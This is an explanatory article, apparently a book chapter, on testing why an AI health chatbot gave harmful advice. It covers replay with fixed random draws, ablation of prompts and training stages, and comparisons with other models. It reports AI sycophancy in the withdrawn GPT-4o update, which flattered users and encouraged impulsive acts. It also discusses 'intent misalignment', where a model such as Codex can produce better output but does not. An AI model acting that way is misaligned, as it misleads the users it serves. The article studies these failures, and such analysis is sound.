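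Suppose the chatbot's advice depended on a single token, with "call" at 94 per cent and "rest" at 6 per cent. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.06 and −2.81, so the model picks "rest" only if the random number for "rest" exceeds the one for "call" by more than 2.75. Rerunning the unchanged system with the original random numbers always produces "rest" again. If a better instruction had cut the probability of "rest" to 2 per cent, the gap would have had to exceed 3.89. Anyone can check whether it did if the operator stored the random numbers, but if only the text survives, the analyst knows only that the gap exceeded 2.75.

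Ravfogel and colleagues infer the noise from the text in this way. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) instead save the state of the random number generator at each token, which takes little memory. In their example, a model writes that its favourite colour is blue and adds that it is the colour of the sea. They change "blue" to "purple" and regenerate the text after it. With new noise, the model thanks the user for asking, while with the original noise it adds that purple is the colour of lavender, which keeps the form of the original reply.

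These answers depend on how the software draws its tokens. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four outcomes, A to D, with probabilities of 25, 25, 30 and 20 per cent. One way to draw is to lay the outcomes end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and see where a random number lands. If B occurs, the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under a different treatment, the probabilities would have been 0, 25, 25 and 50 per cent, and the same number would have landed on C, or on D if the line listed D before C. Both orders give the same probabilities, so no amount of data on outcomes can show which is correct. The chance that a particular change would have prevented a particular error therefore depends partly on an assumption about the sampler.

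Gumbel-max avoids the odder results. It switches from the actual outcome to another only if the change made the other relatively more likely, so here it could never switch from B to C. But as *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out, this method always raises the probability of the token the model actually wrote. In a case about harmful advice, it is therefore more likely than new draws to support the conclusion that the advice would have come anyway. Software has an advantage over hospital patients here, because an operator can record which method the server used.

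*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) extends fixed-noise counterfactuals to an agent and its environment, to find out what would have happened with a different prompt. The approach gets harder as the two runs diverge, because once an early word changes, the random numbers saved for the fiftieth token apply to a different sentence. Shah leaves this problem for later work.

### Obstacles to exact replay

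Even repeating the original conversation unchanged is difficult. Thinking Machines found that other users' traffic affects the rounding and therefore the text. A different chip or software version can also change the text. Preventing the effect of traffic slows the system down. In Thinking Machines' test, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same kind of remedy for SGLang, a program that runs models on servers. To replay a harmful conversation exactly, an operator must have turned on such an option before the harm occurred.

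The surroundings change too. A web page the chatbot consulted may have new text by the time of the test. An agent's tools may have lasting effects, such as a payment, and Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools that give the same result each time. Canale and Soulis avoided the problem by simulating the whole shop. Before changing anything, their software repeats every recorded action and checks that every result is identical. The failed runs they kept had 66 steps on average. A real system with a 99 per cent chance of matching the original at each step would match throughout a run of that length only about half the time.

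A tester can estimate a failure rate without an exact replay. Small differences in rounding are another source of chance, and the tester can include them by running the test under ordinary traffic. A changed web page matters more, because it gives the model a different input.

### Rerun rates and fault

If the chatbot gives the bad advice on all 200 reruns, the error was not due to chance, but its cause is still unknown. The developer may have told the chatbot not to alarm users, which would be a design flaw if the model would recognise the emergency without that instruction. Or the model may never have learned what the symptoms mean, which is a limit of its ability. Either cause would produce the same count. In the triage experiment, a program built around nursing guidelines corrected most of the errors that the bare model made on every run.

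A low failure rate does not clear the developer either, since with enough users even a rare error will reach some of them. And a developer whose chatbot gives the right advice on 94 per cent of reruns can hardly claim that the model was incapable of giving it.

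## Removing parts of the system and testing what the model was able to do

Rerunning a model that always gives bad advice is not enough to show whether it lacks the ability to do better or has the ability but doesn't use it. Some people think a failure is blameworthy only if the model had an ability it didn't use. They judge people similarly, and think a nurse who knows the signs of a clot and says nothing has done worse than one who was never taught to spot them.

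### A definition of unused ability

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues tried to make this idea testable. They had built Codex at OpenAI by fine-tuning a language model on public code. Informally, they called a system misaligned if it is "capable" of a task but "chooses" not to do it, and incompetent if it lacks the ability. They kept the quotation marks because it is unclear whether a model intends anything.

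Their appendix replaces the two words with conditions. A model counts as capable of a task if either of these is true:

- A tester can get the model to do it by rewording the prompt, by fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, by "model surgery" (altering the finished network directly), or by another technique that draws on an ability already there instead of adding one.
- The model can do some other task that requires this one.

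A model is intent misaligned if it gives answer B when the user would prefer answer A, even though it can give A and can distinguish situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. Chen and colleagues offer these as sufficient conditions and say that nobody yet has a satisfactory formal definition.

The chatbot's 188 good replies out of 200 show that its model can give the right advice. A tester could check whether the model can also tell emergencies from harmless complaints by asking it to sort messages into those two groups.

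Chen and colleagues tested Codex on 158 problems from HumanEval, their own set of short programming tasks, each with tests that check the code. For 30 of the problems they also wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a count that is off by one. Before each task they placed three solved examples from other problems, either all correct or all buggy. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. An instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

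Codex wrote better code after correct examples than after buggy ones, so Chen and colleagues concluded that it was capable of writing better code after the buggy ones too. Their evidence for the other condition was weaker, because they assumed, without testing it, that a little fine-tuning would teach Codex to detect the instruction.

Chen and colleagues also worried that they had found a robustness failure, in which buggy examples unlike anything in the training data might have left the model unable to write good code. They thought this unlikely because public code is full of such bugs. The gap may grow with model size simply because small models seldom write correct code and so have little accuracy to lose. Codex is now outdated, and its largest version solved 29 per cent of HumanEval problems at the first attempt.

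The health chatbot raises a difficulty that Codex did not. The definition depends on what the user wants, but the model in a product also follows the developer's instructions. If the developer demands short answers and the chatbot drops a warning to comply, it is misaligned with the user while doing what the developer asked. The model's lack of ability also does not excuse the developer. A company that sells a health chatbot that cannot recognise a clot may be more at fault than one whose capable model occasionally makes a mistake.

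### Information that never reaches the answer

More recent experiments have looked for unused ability inside the network. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure a model's knowledge of a fact by taking every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer and scoring both:

knowledge = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

They calculated this once with scores from the model's visible behaviour, such as the probability it gives each answer, and once with scores from a probe. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the numbers a model computes while producing its answer.

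On about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a particular book, the probe detected more knowledge than the visible scores did in all three small open models tested. The relative gap averaged 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who relied on reruns would have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge to answer those questions.

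But in those cases Gekhman and colleagues had to add the right answer to the list themselves, so the model could not have helped a user who didn't already have it. When the probe chose among answers the model had actually produced, the relative gain in accuracy was a more modest 12 per cent. An older result is weaker evidence still. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reports that on one set of facts a small Llama model ranked the right answer first 17 per cent of the time and in its top five 58 per cent of the time, but a model that spreads its guesses over five candidates has little ability to pick out the right one.

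A medical experiment is closer to the chatbot's case, because deciding whether a message describes an emergency requires no list of candidates. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, 400 patient cases, 144 of them hazardous. Its replies flagged 65 of the hazards, or 45 per cent. When a probe was given one hazardous and one harmless case, it scored the hazardous one higher 98 per cent of the time. Basu and colleagues describe the 53-point difference as a gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

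That figure exaggerates the gap. It subtracts a detection rate from a measure of ranking, which is a different quantity. A better program for reading the replies, which recognised advice such as "contact the patient's doctor", raised the detection rate to 73 per cent. The mix of cases may also have helped the probe. Of the 200 cases written by a doctor, 132 were hazardous, compared with only 12 of the 200 real patient messages. A probe that could only identify each case's source would still rank the pairs correctly about 83 per cent of the time.

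Basu and colleagues then tried several ways of changing the model's internal processing so that its replies would include the information. The best method pushed the network's internal signals in the direction that distinguished detected hazards from missed ones. It corrected 19 of the 79 misses but made the model miss four of the 65 hazards it had correctly detected. Another method amplified 20 internal features associated with hazards and corrected none of the misses.

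These experiments support the premise of Chen and colleagues' definition, because they show that a model can contain useful information and still answer wrongly. They also make the definition harder to apply. Successful surgery would have proved that Qwen could flag the hazards, but it worked for only about a quarter of the misses. The probe shows that the information was present, but it learned from doctors' labels, so some of the skill in using that information may be the probe's. Whether a model counts as capable depends on which techniques the tester tries, and on whether they draw out an existing ability or add a new one. The nursing guideline in the triage experiment, for instance, may have helped by supplying rules that the model had never learned.

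The developer may be able to use the information even if nobody can make the model use it. Basu and colleagues suggest running a probe as a separate monitor that refers doubtful cases to a person.

### Removing one part at a time

To find out where a failure arose, a tester can remove parts of the system (ablation) and compare the failure rates before and after each removal.

Instructions are the easiest part to remove. Suppose the chatbot's developer had told it to keep its answers short, and 12 of 200 reruns with that instruction (6 per cent) gave unsafe advice. The tester then deletes the instruction, draws another 200 replies and finds two unsafe ones (1 per cent). If the instruction had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large only about 1 per cent of the time. The true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from about one to nine percentage points. Both tests used the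 same weights, so missing medical knowledge cannot explain most of the original failures.

Real models show similar effects. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models questions, including some based on satire or misinformation, and varied the developer's instructions. Instructions to be brief significantly reduced resistance to misinformation in 11 of the models, by up to 20 per cent. They suggest that a short answer leaves too little room to explain why a claim is false. They used several wordings of both the neutral instructions and those asking for brevity, so it is less likely that one odd phrase produced the result.

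The effect of an instruction also depends on the model. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that the same request for brevity shortened large models' answers by 60 per cent and small models' by 15 per cent. A tester therefore has to use the same model as the product did.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a commercial example from April 2026. Engineers had told Claude Code, a programming agent, to write at most 25 words between actions and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. After users complained about quality, the engineers removed the instructions line by line and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed that the length limits had lowered two models' scores by 3 per cent. Anthropic withdrew the limits four days after their release.

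If the chatbot searches the web, the tester can also remove a page it retrieved. Deleting an article about muscle strain removes a misleading suggestion but also leaves the model with less to read, so replacing it with a reliable article of similar length gives a cleaner comparison. If the bad advice then disappears, the error probably came from the search.

A safeguard that checks finished replies can be tested without rerunning the model. If the developer had switched off such a check, the tester can apply it to the reply that harmed the user. If the check always gives the same result on the same text, this shows whether it would have stopped that reply, which rerunning the model with new random draws cannot show. The tester should also apply the check to good replies, since a check that blocks everything would have stopped the harmful one too.

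A tester examining a fine-tuning stage needs copies of the model from before and after it, which usually only the developer has. If the earlier copy recognises the emergency and the later one doesn't, fine-tuning either erased the ability or taught the model not to show it. The comparison is rough if the earlier copy is a base model, because a base model continues text and so needs a different prompt.

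Training data is the hardest part to remove. Data attribution means estimating how much particular training documents contributed to an answer. The direct method is to train the model again without them, but a new training seed alone can change many answers, as the *PolyPythias* runs showed. The tester would need several runs with the documents and several without, which costs far too much for a large model. A common shortcut, the influence function, estimates the effect of removing one document from the finished weights:

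change in f ≈ (1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹∇L

Here f is the log-probability of the bad answer, n is the number of training documents, and L is the model's prediction error on the document in question. ∇ is the slope with respect to the weights, and H describes how the average training error curves around them. The formula assumes that training has settled at a minimum and that the removal barely moves the weights. Large models usually stop training before they reach a minimum, and H is so large that software must approximate it. The estimate gets worse if the tester removes thousands of documents at once, but removing only one may change nothing because many others contain the same mistake.

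### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI in effect performed an ablation on ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, by withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then its default model. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning excessively flattering and agreeable. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

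OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Within days, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail. In one stage of training, software scores the model's replies using several reward signals and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

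Before the release, automated tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new version, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag the problem. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal channel to discuss the version's sycophancy. Whether OpenAI should have acted on those doubts depends on what reasonable care required.

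OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and reported that this removed much of the harm. The weights had not changed, so the updated model must have been capable, under Chen and colleagues' definition, of less sycophantic replies. The company then restored an earlier version, which it described as more balanced. This rollback is evidence that the update as a whole had made things worse, but it does not show which change was responsible because it reversed all the changes at once. OpenAI did not publish failure rates for either version.

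The restored version was a poor baseline. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it dated from late March, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, included it among the updates he called too sycophantic. The company did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The comparison therefore measured only what the April update added. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) points out that no single feature turns sycophancy on or off, and that OpenAI had not arranged independent checks of its fixes.

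There may have been no version free of sycophancy to restore. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that every model tested, including those in the leading chat products of September 2026, gave more reasons for a user's initial leaning than against it. This imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024.

### Interactions, side effects and hindsight

OpenAI's changes appeared to do harm only in combination, and Anthropic likewise said its length limits did damage together with other prompt changes. Removing parts one at a time can misrepresent such cases. Suppose the health chatbot has two instructions, to be brief and to avoid alarming users, and that its failure rate is 6 per cent with both and 1 per cent with neither. If the extra failures occur only when both instructions are present, deleting either one lowers the rate to 1 per cent, so each looks fully responsible. If either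 instruction is enough to cause them, deleting only one leaves the rate at 6 per cent, so both look harmless.

A tester can avoid this mistake by trying every combination of parts kept and removed. Two instructions have four combinations, but ten parts have 1,024, which takes 204,800 replies at 200 reruns each. Dividing up the responsibility afterwards is partly a matter of convention. The Shapley value, a standard method, averages each part's effect over every order of removal. It would assign 2.5 percentage points to each instruction in both versions of the example, although deleting one instruction prevents the failure in one version and does nothing in the other.

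Parts inside the network interact too. Basu and colleagues found that amplifying the hazard features changed nothing, and suggested that later layers had compensated. A null result from this kind of intervention is therefore weak evidence that a feature doesn't matter.

Changing a part can also cause new failures. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models on 390 conversations that invited sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserved reassurance. A system prompt that emphasised facts reduced sycophancy in every model, but all eight then withheld warranted reassurance more often. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate rose from 0.9 to 15.5 per cent, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash from 5.5 to 41.8 per cent. Before concluding that the chatbot's developer should have deleted the brevity instruction, a tester would have to check how longer answers affect other users, some of whom might stop reading before they reach the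 warning.

A tester who already knows which message failed can try one change after another until something seems to fix it. If the tester tries 20 useless changes, and each has a 5 per cent chance of seeming to work by luck, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. Testing the apparent fix again on fresh reruns guards against this.

Testing a system after a failure does not recreate the developer's position before the release, when any of countless messages might have failed. Basu and colleagues could train their probe only because doctors had already labelled 400 cases, and a developer who did not suspect a problem with clots might have had no reason to collect such labels. The decline caused by Anthropic's length limits was easier to catch. The engineers found it by deleting lines and running more tests, which they could have done before the release, and the company now plans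 to do this for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

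## Comparing the model with other models

Rerunning a system or removing its parts tests only the system that caused the harm. But a developer can usually choose between models, and if another model would have sent the user with the swollen leg to hospital, the user may ask why the developer didn't use it. The other model then serves as a comparator, the standard against which a tester measures the system's conduct.

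### Negligent falsehoods

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) make a strong case for judging systems this way in *Truthful AI*. They wanted rules against AI systems that deceive people. Penalties for human lying often depend on the speaker's intent, a test that is hard to apply to a language model. A rule that systems may say only what they believe would leave a loophole, because a developer could build a system that believes convenient falsehoods. Evans and colleagues therefore set beliefs aside and define a negligent falsehood as a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where it should have been "feasible for an AI system to understand this". The words "an AI system" matter because they don't refer to the particular system that made the statement.

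Evaluators may use anything learned since to decide whether a statement was false, but they may judge whether it was negligent using only what the system could easily have found out at the time and what its developer should have given it. For example, a scan that later reveals a clot is evidence that the chatbot's advice was wrong but not that it was negligent, while the symptoms in the user's message are evidence of both.

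Evans and colleagues propose two ways to establish what was feasible. One is to put other systems with a similar purpose in as similar a situation as possible. They imagine an AI system that sells hats and claims they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only UVB. The claim is negligent if almost all other sales systems, asked about the same hats, would say something much closer to the truth, such as "I don't know."

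Under this test, the weakness of the hat seller's own model is no defence. Evans and colleagues argue that if it were, unscrupulous companies would have a reason to release systems that are weak or merely seem weak. The English court similarly held that best efforts did not excuse the farmer with the hayrick.

Comparing a system with similar ones has several problems. A new kind of product has no similar systems, and a single system may dominate a small market. All hat-selling systems may also have the same incentive to exaggerate, which would make a false claim look normal. Evaluators could build an honest hat seller for comparison, but doing this for every trade would be expensive, and they would have to decide how to weigh honesty against selling hats.

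Their other proposal uses a benchmark group of AI systems. Evaluators score the accuracy of statements from 0 to 1. For a clear claim, the score is the probability that it is true. They then train a varied group of AI systems to predict these scores, with just enough computing power to set a fair standard. A statement is negligent if the evaluators and the group both score it below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the evaluators give the hat claim 0.1. If the group gives it 0.2, the claim was negligent. If the group gives it 0.6, the claim was probably false, but AI systems of the time could not have been expected to notice.

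The benchmark group doesn't need to specialise in a task such as selling hats or giving medical advice, so evaluators can use it in many fields. However, Evans and colleagues note that evaluators may find it harder to score single statements consistently than to compare two. Somebody must also decide how capable the group should be for the comparison to be fair, which comes close to answering the original question by human judgement. With either method, the standard rises as AI improves, which Evans and colleagues regard as an advantage.

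When they turn from statements to whole systems, they also concede that every system might produce negligent falsehoods, even the best one anybody could build. Any system will probably behave erratically on some inputs and produce falsehoods that almost all its rivals would recognise, though each rival would fail on other inputs.

### Near-equal models

Near-equal models have almost the same overall accuracy on a task. Researchers call a collection of them a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of a crime. The usual definition is

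R(ε) = {h : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε}

where h is any model of the kind under study, L(h) is the share of cases it gets wrong, h* is the model with the fewest errors, and ε is the tolerance. If models in the set make different predictions about the same person, researchers speak of predictive multiplicity.

Suppose the best model for detecting clots makes 50 errors on 1,000 patients. With a tolerance of one percentage point, any model with up to 60 errors counts as near-equal. Another model makes 55 errors, 30 of them on the same patients. Each of the other 20 patients whom the best model misjudged can truthfully say that a near-equal model would have got their case right. But if the hospital had used that model instead, it would have misjudged 25 patients whom the best model judged correctly.

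Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, reviewed 80 papers on the subject and described three kinds of decision that lead developers to one near-equal model over another. Developers make an intentional choice knowing its effect, as when they pick a simple model that staff can understand. A conventional choice follows habit or convenience, as when they use a neural network where something simpler would do. An arbitrary choice, such as the training seed, has an effect that nobody can predict before training. Most real decisions mix the three. It is hard to blame a developer for an unlucky seed itself, but one who followed convention could often have checked whether it suited the product.

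Their review also proposes a stricter definition, under which two models are near-equal only if their scores are close on every measure that matters for the use. For the health chatbot, that would mean counting missed emergencies and false alarms separately.

### Retraining with new seeds

The early evidence on near-equal models came from researchers who trained the same model many times, changing only the training seed. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On a standard test of 9,815 questions, all 100 versions scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. They all got the same 6,526 questions right and the same 526 wrong. A typical version made about 1,550 errors, so for roughly two-thirds of them, at least one other version had the correct answer.

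The versions differed far more on sentences unlike those in their training data. One set of questions tested whether a model wrongly treats "the doctor visited the lawyer" as implying "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these questions ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, a spread nobody could have predicted from the standard scores.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues found the same pattern in image models in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained 50 copies of an image classifier with different seeds. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs but 2.4 on heavily pixelated versions. They also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training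 data than on the standard test. A clinic with that camera might have received a better or worse copy by luck. Its supplier could have found out which by testing the copies on that camera's images, and D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing models under the conditions in which people will use them.

On familiar kinds of input, testing more copies helps much less. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained a small image classifier 60,000 times at each of four training lengths. After the longest training, average accuracy was 94.4 per cent and the luckiest runs exceeded 95. But when Jordan split the test images into halves, the quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 per cent, so the lucky models were hardly any better on new images. One particular image was classified correctly in 36.2 per cent of runs, but a developer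 who didn't know that this image was coming had no way to choose one of those models.

Jordan found real differences in quality between runs when the test images differed in kind from the training images, and when training was unstable, as in fine-tuning a larger version of BERT. In those cases it makes sense to train several copies and keep the best, but nobody can choose a good seed in advance. When Zhou and colleagues compared five seeds across many language tasks, accuracy on some tasks varied widely, but no seed did consistently better than the rest.

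### Near-equal models in Catalan prisons

Near-equal models can also agree on most individual cases, as Singh and Castillo found in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (June 2026). They studied prisons in Catalonia, where staff have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. Their data covered 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, with 43 facts about the person in each record and whether they returned to prison under a new sentence within five years. The researchers built scoring systems that add up whole-number points for risk factors, and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019. By running their search from ten seeds, they collected 78 models that came within one percentage point of the best they had found and had similarly small differences in error rates between groups.

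The 78 models gave quite different numbers of points to the same facts. Even so, two models picked at random made the same prediction about a random person 91 per cent of the time, and all 78 made the same prediction for nearly 70 per cent of people. Most of the differing predictions were for people whose scores were close to the cut-off.

Equal accuracy does not guarantee this much agreement. If r of K models misjudge a person, then r × (K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person, so disagreement is greatest when errors are spread evenly across people. The simplest scoring systems in the study were wrong about 35 per cent of the time. With 78 models at that error rate, the formula Singh and Castillo derive would allow average agreement as low as 54 per cent. The observed figure was much higher because the models mostly misjudged the same people.

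An inmate whom all 78 models wrongly labelled a likely reoffender therefore cannot point to any of them as a better alternative. This is only limited evidence that the error was unavoidable, because all the models learned from the same records and had the same simple form. Singh and Castillo think their extra requirements, such as similar error rates for different groups, may have increased agreement among the models. Earlier work on other data, including records from the American reoffending tool COMPAS, often reported more disagreement.

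They also propose using the remaining disagreements by giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the models assigns. Compared with a typical single scoring system, this policy reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as reoffenders from 43 to 28 per cent, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17 to 31 per cent. An institution that trains several models can thus see which cases are doubtful before any harm occurs, and decide who should bear the risk of error.

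### Conditions on a fair comparison

For almost any single error, there is a possible model that avoids it. For example, a program that always answers "clot" is right about every patient who has one. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, count 2ᴺ possible ways to answer N yes-or-no cases, which is more than 10³⁰ for 100 patients. They note that training may be unable to find some of the models in this set that perform almost equally well. The mere existence of a model that would have given the harmed user good advice is therefore no evidence against the developer.

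The comparison does become evidence if the alternative meets these conditions:

- It was available when the developer had to choose.
- It was as good overall, counting the errors it would have added as well as those it would have removed.
- The developer could have picked it without knowing about this case.
- The developer could have afforded it.

American discrimination law has had to deal with the third condition. A firm can be liable if its way of choosing employees, borrowers or tenants disadvantages a protected group, even if it did not intend to discriminate. The firm may reply that it needs the practice for its business, but the claimant can still win by producing a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the business equally well. Models that perform almost equally well often treat groups differently, so a claimant may be able to find such an alternative by computer.

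Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show why a court should not accept every model that a claimant finds. Once the data have been collected, anyone can write a rule that performs perfectly on them by looking up the answers. They also describe a firm with two models that look identical in every test before release. The firm picks one arbitrarily, and data on real applicants later show that the other discriminates less. The firm already had the better model but could not have known before release which one it was.

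They conclude that a court should use data from before the release when asking whether the firm did wrong, and all the data when deciding which model the firm should use from now on. They count a model as an alternative only if one can reasonably project that it will be at least as accurate as the firm's model and significantly less discriminatory. They say "project" because no unseen data are left for an impartial test by the time of a trial. A court must therefore consider, for instance, whether a claimant's very complex model merely fits past data.

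Laufer and colleagues also examine the excuse that searching for a less discriminatory model is too hard. They prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method solves every such problem efficiently. But a firm with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a model as close to the least discriminatory one as it liked, so it could use this excuse only for missing small improvements.

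In one experiment by Laufer and colleagues, a simulated firm retrained a model on resampled data, compared up to 100 versions and kept the one with the smallest gap between groups. On fresh data, this reduced the gap by about one percentage point on average and slightly improved the model's usefulness. But the chosen version was the best on fresh data in only 37 per cent of searches. In the rest, the firm had rejected a version that turned out to discriminate less. With a smaller set of credit records, the firm picked the best version about 1 per cent of the time and did not reliably reduce the gap. The researchers therefore warn against punishing firms merely because they rejected a model that later proved better.

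This does not excuse a developer who never looked for a fairer model. Dai and colleagues found that a model picked at random from the near-equal set is much less fair than the fairest one in it. A regulator has only limited data, so it may be uncertain whether a better alternative exists. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out a statistical test that assumes a less discriminatory alternative does not exist unless the data are strong enough to reject that assumption.

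Some models are so complex that training enough versions to explore the near-equal set would be impractical. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of HireVue, a recruitment company whose clients include over a third of America's 100 largest firms. A developer who buys a model from someone else has less of an excuse, because comparing five finished models on a few thousand messages requires no training.

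The third condition is harder to meet in injury cases than in discrimination cases. A gap between groups is an average, which a firm can estimate before release. But one bad reply to one user is a single event, and Jordan's experiment shows that such events often can't be predicted from a model's average.

### When every model fails

Suppose instead that every model on the market tells the user to rest and wait. The error may still have been avoidable, because the models may share a flaw. The hat sellers who all exaggerate are an example of the same problem, and an industry's customs can be careless for similar reasons. Developers use much of the same training data and copy one another's methods. According to the review of 80 papers, conventional choices in particular make different developers' models behave alike. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *Allocation Multiplicity* that biases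 in the available data can make every near-equal model rate some qualified people as risky, in which case drawing more models from the same set does not help those people.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two language models that both got a question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. They used the stored answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to 14,042 others. In the larger group of models, the wrong answers matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent if the models had picked wrong answers at random. In the smaller group, they matched 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two models from different companies, with no publicly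 stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

These models are from 2025 or earlier. If the link with accuracy has held, today's models may resemble each other even more.

The figures probably overstate how much the models share a flaw. Some wrong options look plausible to everyone, and some questions have a wrong answer marked as correct. McCoy and colleagues suspected such errors in some of the 526 questions that all their versions failed. Agreement on wrong answers also doesn't measure how often two models fail on the same question, which is what matters to someone who needed only one of them to get it right.

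In an experiment on hiring, Kim and colleagues had language models rank job applicants for up to 20 simulated firms, each of which interviewed its top quarter. With 20 firms, each using a model chosen at random, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3 per cent. Some of this agreement is legitimate, since applicants who are a poor match for the job should rank low at every firm.

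Shared errors also distort the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates less accurate models, because it marks wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answers itself. The benchmark group that Evans and colleagues propose could overlook shared errors in the same way, as could a tester who uses a language model to decide which of the chatbot's replies were safe.

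If all the models fail, the tester needs evidence from outside the group, such as whether a careful nurse would have recognised the emergency from the same message.

### Five models and one message

Suppose a tester sends the harmed user's message 2,000 times to each of five models. One is the model the chatbot uses, which gives unsafe advice 6 per cent of the time. The tester adapts the chatbot's instructions to each of the four rival models, as a developer would have done. The table gives the results, along with some other invented facts. The yearly figures assume that all 40,000 conversations resemble this one.

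| Model | Unsafe replies | Unsafe replies a year | Other facts | Fair comparator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival 1 | 0.5% | 200 | Released two months after the injury | No |
| Rival 2 | 1% | 400 | Sends most people with stiff legs after a run to hospital | No |
| Rival 3 | 2% | 800 | On sale at the time for a similar price, with no more false alarms | Yes, if earlier tests would have favoured it |
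| Chatbot's model | 6% | 2,400 | | |
| Rival 4 | 8% | 3,200 | On sale at the time for less | No |

Any of the rivals would probably have given this user good advice. Even rival 4 had a 92 per cent chance of doing so, so a claimant could say that it would more likely than not have prevented the bad reply. Yet choosing rival 4 would have led to 800 more unsafe replies a year. The comparison that Evans and colleagues propose has the same problem. It would class the chatbot's reply as a negligent falsehood because almost any other system would have done better, but it would class each of rival 1's 200 unsafe replies the same way. To judge the developer's choice of model, the tester has to compare failure rates rather than single replies.

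Even the rates in the table are slightly unfair to the developer. The tester chose this message because the chatbot's model had failed on it, and rival 3 may do worse on messages that nobody has complained about. A better test would use varied emergency messages written by someone who doesn't know about the case. If the chatbot's model and rival 3 did equally well on those, the developer would be in the same position as the firm with two identical-looking models.

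If rival 3 still missed 2 per cent of emergencies and the chatbot's model missed 6 per cent, a large enough ordinary comparison before release could have revealed the difference. With 200 emergency messages, rival 3 would miss about four and the chatbot's model about 12, but two equally good models would differ by that much by chance roughly one time in 20. With 2,000 messages, they would miss about 40 and 120, and a gap that large would almost never occur by chance.

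The developer could also have used both models and sent the user to emergency care if either advised it. For this exact message, both would fail only 0.12 per cent of the time, because their replies are separate random draws. Across thousands of differently worded messages, the rate at which both fail would probably be higher, since a vague description may cause both models to fail, but it could not exceed rival 3's rate. Using both models would produce more false alarms, and the developer would have to pay to run the second one.

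## Comparing the model with a careful person

Some people would excuse the chatbot only if a careful, competent person, such as a nurse, would also have missed the emergency, regardless of what other models would have done. Courts apply a similar standard to people. Rane points out that the law's reasonable person is not the average person, since the average driver may occasionally text at the wheel and the reasonable driver does not.

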